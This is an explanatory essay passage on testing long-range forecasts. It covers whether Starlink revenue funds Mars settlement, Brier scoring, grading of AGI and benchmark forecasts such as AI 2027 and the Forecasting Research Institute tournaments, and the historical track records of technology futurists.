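Optimists argue that satellite internet pays for the rockets that settlement needs, so their case doesn't yet depend on customers buying tickets to Mars. Roytburg similarly describes Starlink's revenue as helping to fund everything else. Earlier plans had no such source of income. Apollo relied on Congress, and O'Neill's power stations could earn money only after somebody had paid for the colony. Starlink already has 13.6 million subscribers, and each new generation of its satellites gives SpaceX a reason to build larger and cheaper rockets. Musk also held about 85% of the votes when SpaceX filed its prospectus, so he could spend the profits on Mars even if most other shareholders objected.

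The accounts support part of this argument. In 2025 the connectivity business earned $7.2 billion before depreciation and certain other costs, by SpaceX's own adjusted measure. It spent $4.2 billion on new satellites and equipment, leaving $3 billion, almost exactly what SpaceX spent on Starship research and development. Starlink could have covered Starship's research that year, but nothing would have remained for the Space business's $3.8 billion in capital spending or the much larger spending on AI. In the first quarter of 2026 the same calculation leaves $755 million, less than the $930 million spent on Starship research.

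Starlink's profits have grown since, with operating income reaching $2.4 billion between July and September. But Sriram reports that its average monthly revenue per subscriber has fallen from $99 in 2023 to $69 as it sells cheaper plans in poorer countries. More importantly, SpaceX can choose what to do with the money, and in the same three months it spent $16.4 billion of its $19.6 billion in capital spending on AI. Orbital data centres could eventually connect AI and space expansion, because launching a million tonnes a year for them would match the 5 million tonnes of the Mars example within five years. But SpaceX doesn't expect to begin deploying them until 2028 at the earliest, and if computing is cheaper on the ground, that source of demand for rockets will disappear.

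The price of a Starship launch for outside customers would test whether satellite revenue is making space travel cheaper. An optimist could predict that it will fall below $500 per kilogram by the end of 2032. A doubter who expects SpaceX to keep the savings, or to find that the rocket needs costly repairs between flights, would predict a higher price. A low price would not show that SpaceX was spending its satellite profits on settlement, because cheaper launches would also help the company launch more satellites. Spending on life-support systems, Mars landings and equipment for making fuel there would be better evidence, since internet customers have no use for them. If Starlink earned tens of billions of dollars a year through the 2030s and SpaceX still spent almost nothing on these, the optimists' argument would have failed.

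The number of people living beyond Earth is a more direct test of settlement. It was three when the first crew moved into the International Space Station in November 2000, and in 2026 it was usually about ten, counting China's station. If it kept doubling every fifteen years, as it has since 2000, it would reach a million in about 250 years. Two small numbers are a poor basis for such a long extrapolation, and cheap rockets could change the trend quickly. But for Musk's city to reach a million people forty years after the first ship, the number would have to double about every two and a half years, so a working Mars programme should soon have a population clearly larger than a few government crews.

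## Scoring a forecast before its final date

Counting every few years how many people live in space can test a forecast of space expansion decades before its final date. Early checks on AGI forecasts work similarly, but each result has to be converted into a score, usually the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between someone's stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whether or not it rains.

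Forecasters can expect their best score when they state what they really believe. If someone believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The last term is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who believes 70% can therefore expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 50%, and 0.30 if she says 100%. If the gap between forecast and outcome were not squared, she could expect 0.42 from saying 70% and only 0.30 from saying 100%, so exaggerating would improve her expected score.

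Brier scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions, because anyone can get an excellent score by forecasting near-certainties. The scores also barely distinguish between very small probabilities. If AGI doesn't arrive by some date, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.0001 and one who gave it 0.01% scores practically zero, although their probabilities differed by a factor of 100.

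### How many questions it takes

Suppose that each of a series of unrelated events has a 60% chance of happening. A careful forecaster says 60% every time, and an overconfident rival says 90%. If the first event happens, the rival's squared error is 0.01 and the careful forecaster's is 0.16, so the rival has a 60% chance of being ahead after one event. That chance falls to 17% after ten events and to less than 0.1% after 100. Smaller errors take more events to detect. A rival who says 70% has about a 13% chance of being ahead after 100 events.

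Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to separate accurate forecasters from lucky ones. The Good Judgment Project, which identified the original superforecasters, needed nine months to collect enough answers. AGI, on any one definition, arrives at most once, so even when the forecast date comes, the single result can't show who forecast it well.

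### Years in which nothing happens

A year without AGI can also be used to compare forecasters who gave different probabilities of AGI arriving that year. Suppose ten such years pass. A forecaster who gave AGI a 10% chance each year gave this outcome a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, while one who gave it a 1% chance each year gave this outcome 90%. The evidence favours the second forecaster by about 2.6 to 1, so someone who had thought the two equally credible should now give the second a 72% chance of being right.

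| Years without AGI | Probability from the 10%-a-year forecaster | Probability from the 1%-a-year forecaster | Ratio in favour of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 2.6 |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 6.7 |
| 30 | 4% | 74% | 17 |

The arrival of AGI would be much stronger evidence. If it came in the third year, the forecaster at 10% a year would have given that year about an 8% chance at the outset, and the one at 1% a year about a 1% chance, so the arrival would favour the first forecaster by more than 8 to 1.

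A consistent forecaster can produce a date that keeps receding, though people often treat such a date as proof of bad faith. Someone who always gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the coming year has a median date between six and seven years away. If ten years pass without AGI, her median is still between six and seven years away, so her date has moved by a decade. Her original forecast gave ten years without AGI a 35% chance, and scoring that probability already counts those years against her. Counting the moved date as well would penalise her twice.

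A forecaster who puts all their probability on later years is not penalised when earlier years pass without AGI. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive in 2045 and someone who is sure that it never will both give every year before 2045 a 100% chance of passing without it. Ten years without AGI favour both of them over the 1% forecaster by 1.1 to 1, but don't distinguish between the two. Either could claim a perfect record in 2044 without having been tested.

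A forecast's conditions can also weaken this kind of test. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that a leading developer would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. One member put the chance of this at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. If no Automated Coder existed by the later date, that would be an outcome he had given only a 20% chance. But in 2026 the group made clear that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecast no longer applies if governments slow it down.

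### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasters can learn more from events due before AGI if enough of those events have dates. Sarma and colleagues find that the field still has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration, and recommend more tournaments on intermediate milestones. The largest so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

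*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage, four-month tournament with 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about human extinction by 2100.

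Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the first 38 questions with known answers. Four concerned AI: three benchmarks, on competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and understanding long texts (QuALITY), and the year in which an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The participants had given the actual results these probabilities:

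| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% each time.

The experts did better on all four. The four likelihood ratios multiply to about 65 to 1 in their favour, but multiplying them assumes the results are independent, and faster AI progress in general probably raised all four scores together. If the four count as a single result, the evidence favours the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

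The experts may also have been more optimistic about all kinds of technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Optimism made the experts' forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the short-run questions.

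Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The simple rules were hard to beat partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. People who forecast AI should get credit only if their forecasts are more accurate than the trend rule.

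### The expert panel and Todd's scores

The institute has since set up a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which answers new questions every month. The panel's forecasts about AI benchmarks have also mostly been too low. Todd, who joined in August 2025, expected more progress on FrontierMath than most of the panel. AI systems passed his end-of-2026 forecast in 2025, and by September 2026 they were close to the 97% he had forecast for 2030.

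Forecasts about hard programming problems gave a similar result. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hardest problems on the benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented below the article that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. The experts' 2030 forecast therefore failed because of five solved problems, which is weak evidence for judging the forecasters.

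The panel's forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that an AI completes 80% of the time, soon looked too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best measured figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had predicted 6 hours.

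The panel's longer-range answers look even more cautious. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will rise from 3.1 hours to eight in less than six months. Most of the panel must therefore have expected a sharp slowdown. They could be right, since one strong model can put a series temporarily ahead of its trend, but the data up to May showed no sign of a slowdown.

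Todd found that the outcomes of three of his five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, and that his other two forecasts were too low. If these were 80% ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time. He gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the old one. He also hadn't appreciated that when scores on a test grow by a constant percentage, going from 10% to 20% is no harder than going from 2% to 4%.

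The first mistake can be reasonable. A forecaster who can't tell which of two trends will hold may do best to choose a number between them, even though that number is likely to be wrong. She can avoid this by giving a probability for each trend instead.

The largest miss was in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to validate the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

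Todd concludes that the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, because what they expected in six months usually took between six and 18. That standard would be generous if applied to AGI, since a forecast made in 2026 that AGI would arrive in 2036 would count as only a little too optimistic even if it arrived in 2056. Todd also judged only one 18-month period, when AI progressed unusually fast, which makes people who always predict fast progress look the most accurate.

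### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027* describes how AI might progress month by month, ending in systems far more capable than people. This detail makes the scenario easier to check but less likely to be true. It was published without a probability that all of it would happen, so it can't have a Brier score. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the authors, says they wanted it to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that its timeline was close to the lead author's median when they began writing.

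*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario. A score of 1 means that progress kept up, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The paper estimates the pace for 2025 at about 0.65. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. *AI 2027* had forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%.

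The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category and averaging the groups gives 58 to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors chose the grouped figure, although it was less flattering to them, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and they did not want it to dominate the result. This is a sensible reason, but both methods are correct, so critics and admirers could still quote whichever average supports their view.

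It can also be unclear what the forecast was. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a curve from the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on their published graph, which contained an error. Readers saw the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the published forecast, though 1.04 is a better test of the model behind it.

The authors used the pace to adjust their dates. The scenario begins in spring 2025 and reaches full automation of coding about 21 months later, in early 2027. At 65% of that pace, full automation would take 32 months and arrive in late 2027. Superintelligence, due by the end of 2027 in the scenario, would arrive in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

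A later update in 2026 put the pace at roughly 70 to 90%. Progress may have sped up, but the authors had also changed what they counted. They removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the slow SWE-bench result, which would tend to raise the figure. They also removed older predictions about computing power, which would tend to lower it because most of these had been on schedule. The scenario's political forecasts did worse. One was that the Chinese government would be merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of this.

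These grades all cover the part of the scenario before AI research speeds itself up. An AI industry that moves at 75% of the predicted pace until 2027 could then accelerate as described or continue at the same speed. A forecast can fail after fitting for decades, as von Foerster's population formula did.

### Whether early accuracy carries over

The tournament found no support for the idea that people who do well on short-range questions will also be right about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero.

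This finding is limited. Nobody knows the true risks, so the study compared short-run accuracy with people's long-run opinions, not their long-run accuracy. Participants also differed little in short-run accuracy, which would make a real link hard to detect.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared two groups among 421 survey respondents: those who expected AGI, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2030, and those who expected it later. On five benchmarks related to AI research, the second group's forecasts were very slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

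Most of these respondents had found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and they expected fast progress. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were good on benchmarks and worse on the world outside:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
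| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer security tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters also expected only about half the AI revenue that companies went on to earn. Among those who gave 80% ranges, the range included the RE-Bench result for 87% but the actual revenue for only 58%.

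Benchmarks give forecasters a fixed scale, usually with a maximum score, and past results to extrapolate from. Developers also train models to do well on them, which keeps the scores rising. Public concern depends on elections, prices and whatever else worries people that year, and forecasters had much less good data on it. But the advantages of benchmarks don't reliably lead to accurate forecasts. The tournament and the standing panel both missed badly on benchmarks, over longer periods and with participants who expected slower progress.

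An accurate benchmark forecast also does not settle the main disagreement about AGI. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away, differ largely over how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. They could agree on every score for 2027 and still expect AGI to arrive decades apart. Scoring them on those benchmarks would only show who is better at forecasting benchmarks, not who is right about AGI.

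### Agreeing in advance on what would count

Conditional questions deal with this more directly. Forecasters give the probability of a later event, then give it again assuming an earlier event happens. If two people give different probabilities now but would agree if the earlier event happened, that event is a good test of their disagreement.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a small trial in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. Progress would meet this criterion if "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, grew as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

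| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended projects of a month | 20.5% | 18% |

If AI succeeded on month-long projects, the superforecasters would move almost all the way to the experts' view, while the median expert would hardly move. The experts as a group therefore couldn't fairly present such a success as new support for their view. Both groups agreed that AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would tell them little, since many already expected it by 2027. This recorded agreement makes it harder for either side to claim a RE-Bench result as a victory.

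The same numbers show how much a failure should lower a forecast. Suppose that a superforecaster gives AI a 30% chance of succeeding at month-long projects. If her current estimate is 8% and she says that success would raise it to 18%, then to be consistent she must lower it to (0.08 − 0.3 × 0.18) / 0.7, or about 4%, after a failure.

The trial was less successful on social effects. Participants estimated the probability of extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median estimates were above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. A gap remained even when participants assumed that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast. The trial had so few participants that these numbers are only suggestive.

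Researchers can also search systematically for the most informative early questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to name earlier events that would change their estimate of a final one, and to arrange them in branches with a probability for each. The final question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. In all, 21 AI experts took part, alongside skilled generalist forecasters (Metaculus, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). Metaculus then opened the four most informative early questions to the public, each paired with the final one.

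The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* found that neither near-term economic effects nor progress in many AI capabilities would do much to settle the disagreement between people who were worried about AI and people who were not. The worried group would learn most from results in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, while the sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies or from AI systems visibly seeking power. The project was about catastrophe, and sales may matter more for forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

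A conditional forecast does not measure cause and effect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of someone who thinks masks save lives but expects more COVID deaths if the government makes them compulsory, because governments are most likely to require masks when the disease is spreading. Similarly, someone might think AGI more likely if investment in AI doubles, only because investors would be responding to progress. The question can still serve as a test, because investment can be evidence of progress without causing it. But the forecast would mislead a government that wanted to know whether investing more would bring AGI sooner.

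### Scoring people on each other's answers

Scoring questions that resolve early still leaves the final question unscored, possibly for decades. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) therefore suggests also scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. In reciprocal scoring, the organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into two separate groups and asks everyone to predict the other group's median forecast. The organiser can score these predictions as soon as everyone has answered.

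If forecasters expect each other to work hard and look for the truth, each one's best guess about the others' answers should be their own honest estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as the natural one for people to choose when they can't talk to each other but need to agree.

Karger and colleagues tested this on ten questions whose answers would be known within a month, including COVID cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first could win money for a good Brier score, the second for coming close to the answers of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the third only by lottery. On a scale where lower means more accurate, the median scores were −0.53 for Brier scoring, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the lottery. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range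 of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring but better than the lottery.

Karger and colleagues discuss four ways in which it could go wrong:

- Forecasters who think the others are biased may copy the bias.
- Someone with private information may ignore it, because the other group won't have it. Large groups help. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.
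- Everyone may settle on a lazy answer. If all three members of a small contest say that pandemics will kill nobody in the next century, they agree perfectly and all win.
- Friends in different groups may agree on their answers beforehand.

Careful recruitment and anonymity reduce these problems, but they can't correct an error that good forecasters share. In 2022, a participant who predicted that superforecasters would give AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold would have got a perfect reciprocal score, but AI went on to reach gold level. The experiment couldn't test this weakness much either, because people can look up recent oil prices or COVID cases, but there are no comparable data on the arrival of AGI. A high reciprocal score on AGI mainly shows that someone knows what respected forecasters think.

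The institute also asks its panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists, under a definition based on outperforming top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's judgement settles the question, but forecasters must then predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its report on an earlier question of this type. The probability that a panel will agree on an outcome can differ greatly from the probability of the outcome itself. If every panellist thought some outcome 55% likely, each could be almost certain that most of the panel would call it more likely than not, and a careless reader would mistake that near-certainty for the probability of the outcome.

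## Judging forecasters by their track records

People often judge AGI forecasters by their past predictions rather than wait to see whether their current ones come true. Many technology forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s can now be checked because their target dates have passed. Doubters cite the AI pioneers who expected machines to match people by the 1980s, while Ray Kurzweil's admirers cite his claim that 86% of his predictions came true.

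### What became of old forecasts

Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) examined a famous list of predictions from 1967. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) graded forecasts from many sources. It graded 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) applied the same method to forecasts made at least ten years ahead, including some about population and the economy. Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) graded predictions from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020.

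| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Eight judges, on average, called it at least a good prediction that had come true | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 about technology | The event happened close to the forecast date | 38 to 39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, at least ten years ahead | The same | 35% |
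| Kott and Perconti | 81 about military technology | Army scientists judged how far the technology existed | Average mark of 0.76 out of 1 |

Albright's list came from *The Year 2000*, by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. The judges gave high marks to the predictions of cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers throughout business, and their worst marks to the predictions of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in other fields.

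The economist John Kay also reviewed the Hudson Institute's forecasts and found that the predicted artificial moons to light cities, ocean-floor mines and undersea colonies had not appeared. He argues that extrapolating from past progress would have greatly overestimated later advances in materials, transport and medicine, and underestimated them only in electronics. This is a bad precedent for space settlement, which depends heavily on transport and materials.

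Kahn and Wiener's 45% success rate fell far short of the confidence they had expressed. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2017) considers milder readings of this remark but concludes that they expected 90 to 95% of the innovations by 2000. They also listed "less likely" innovations separately and put their chances at up to about 83%, so they must have thought the hundred on the main list were even more likely. If they gave each of those a 92% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score was 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving each a 50% chance.

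Mullins, like Fye and colleagues, counted a forecast as successful if it missed the date by no more than 30% of the time it looked ahead. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. The window widens as forecasts get longer, so Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of a singularity in 2045 would count as correct if it happened at any time from 2033 to 2057. Vinge's 1993 forecast of "within thirty years" could still succeed as late as 2032.

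Although the two studies used the same rule, their results differ for long-range forecasts. Kott and Perconti cite the earlier study's finding that success fell to 14% for forecasts of 11 years or more. Mullins found no decline, with success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond that. The choice of documents probably explains much of the difference. In Mullins' sample, NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which extended measured trends, got 68% right, compared with about 16% for a 1964 poll of experts by the research organisation RAND.

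Kott and Perconti's 0.76 looks much better, partly because they graded differently. A technology counted if anyone in the world had built and tested it, offered it for sale or put it into trial use. Early arrival was not penalized, and the ten assessors could give partial marks. Kott and Perconti also left out vague statements and removed conditions such as "if research makes enough progress". Removing conditions can make a record look worse, as it does with O'Neill's dates for space colonies.

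Their third figure, 89%, was the share of statements that pointed to an area where research had advanced and was still active. By that measure, a forecast of AGI by 2020 would also have counted as correct, because laboratories were working hard on it. But one of their results agrees with Albright's. Forecasts about gathering and processing information scored 0.87 on average, against 0.65 for those about vehicles, weapons and armour.

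In all four studies, the researchers had to work out afterwards what the forecasters had meant. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) used better data, numerical probabilities that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected from people in 1988 and 1997. The forecasts covered periods of 5, 10 and 25 years and concerned two things that seldom change, national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster with time for borders than for nuclear weapons.

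In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on meliorism*, Tetlock and his co-authors say that the study undercuts the common generalisations that specialists can hardly beat well-informed generalists and that accuracy falls the further ahead people look. Tetlock had earlier written that experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", which many took to mean that it reached chance. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* points out that accuracy in his data was still significantly above chance. It also notes that nobody has a comparable set of forecasts reaching more than a century ahead, so no record covers the later part of Musk's timescale for Mars.

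### Early forecasts of thinking machines

In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, forecast that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. He also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem in that time. Simon had helped to write one of the first AI programs, so he knew the field as well as anyone. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, forty years after Simon's forecast.

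Simon went much further in 1965, predicting that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would "substantially be solved" within a generation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. By the mid-1980s AI programs could play good chess and advise on some medical diagnoses, but they could not do most jobs.

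In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They found that over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from older predictions that had already failed. People concluded that expertise didn't help in predicting AI.

AI Impacts later found that the comparison with non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala had thought a column showed whether each person was an expert, but it recorded how the person had reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of the possible methods. A professor who used a mathematical model could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and an amateur who relied on a professor's opinion could be counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

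AI Impacts sorted the predictors by occupation and found that people working specifically on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. This could be because they knew more, or because optimists are more likely to choose that work. Every prediction that had come due by 2012 had failed, so the data could not show which explanation was right or that any group was good at predicting AGI.

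### The records of individual futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history. A common objection is that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. In 2022 he asked the consultancy Arb Research to test that claim by checking predictions made by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were known as the "Big Three" of the field and were famous for their stories rather than for the accuracy of their predictions.

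Arb searched about a third of the non-fiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein for predictions and ignored their novels. It offered critics $5 for each spreadsheet entry they persuaded it to correct. Of the predictions for at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke each got about half right, and Heinlein got about 35% right. Karnofsky thought Asimov's record was impressive, Heinlein's was really bad and the overall record was "fine". He reasoned that these were casual guesses by entertainers, and that people who spend thousands of hours forecasting AI should do better.

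The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict when he scored people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. They all had poor records, including the physicist Michio Kaku at 3%, Kurzweil at 7% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon at 10%. In his view, they applied a few big ideas to every subject without knowing much about it, and seldom studied their own mistakes. He found better records among people with deep knowledge of their field, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge at 50%. But he chose those people from memory, which he admits could bias the comparison.

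Both verdicts could be right, because Karnofsky and Luu graded different people and asked different questions. Karnofsky wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future, and Asimov showed that they can by getting half his predictions right, while Luu was looking for methods a reader should trust today. Luu's standard is more useful to someone planning a career around AGI by 2035, since relying on a method that is wrong half the time could waste a decade.

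Assessments of Kurzweil's record vary the most. He graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off, for a total of 86%. Luu checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia and judged 7% correct. The two figures cover different predictions, so lenient grading can't explain the whole gap. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong found Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 about evenly split between right and wrong, and more than half of his predictions for 2019 wrong.

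Luu objects partly to how Kurzweil handles data. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by "almost a half a year" every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. At that rate, people's remaining life expectancy would increase as they aged. According to Luu, the actual gain in 2001 was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil expected gains of more than a year per year by 2029, so over 15 years he had pushed the predicted date back by about 18 years.

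Futurists tend to score well when they grade their own forecasts. The futurist Andy Hines reports a success rate of about 67% for himself and his colleagues, and contrasts this with Albright's panel, which judged fewer than half of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts successful.

### One prediction, opposite marks

In 1964 RAND's experts forecast that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000. If they meant vaccines against many separate diseases, the forecast came true decades early. It would then get full marks under Kott and Perconti's rule but fail under the 30% rule because it came true too soon. If they meant one vaccine against all bacterial and viral diseases, the forecast was false.

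Kahn and Wiener's institute expected automated grocery and department stores. Kay notes that such stores are technically feasible but people don't want them. The forecast is right if graded as a capability milestone but wrong if graded as an economic one.

Clearer wording reduces disagreement between assessors but doesn't eliminate it. One of Kott and Perconti's statements was that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned. Eight senior Army scientists graded it using the same instructions. Six gave it full marks, one gave it 0.7 and one gave it zero.

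### Choosing which predictions to count

Two tallies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects "the loudest public predictions about AI". By 4 September, its anonymous operators had listed 11 predictions and judged five, only one of which was right. The misses included Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Yet Todd found that most forecasters had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

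Both tallies can be correct. Suppose ten people forecast the same AI milestone, one for each year from 2025 to 2034, and it arrives in 2027. The two boldest, who said 2025 and 2026, were too early, and a ledger of highly publicized predictions would probably include them. But a survey of all ten would find that seven named a year that was too late. Predictions with short deadlines can also be checked sooner, and all five of the ledger's settled predictions were for 2025 or earlier.

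The only success listed in the ledger is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction, in a bet against his colleague Paul Christiano, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In their published exchange, Yudkowsky gave this a chance of at least 16% and Christiano about 8%. The result favours Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1, so he deserves some credit, but he never said that it would probably happen.

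Looking only at successes is just as misleading, because forecasters who are invited to give talks after their predictions come true may only have been lucky. If 1,000 people each make five predictions by tossing a coin, about 31 will get all five right.

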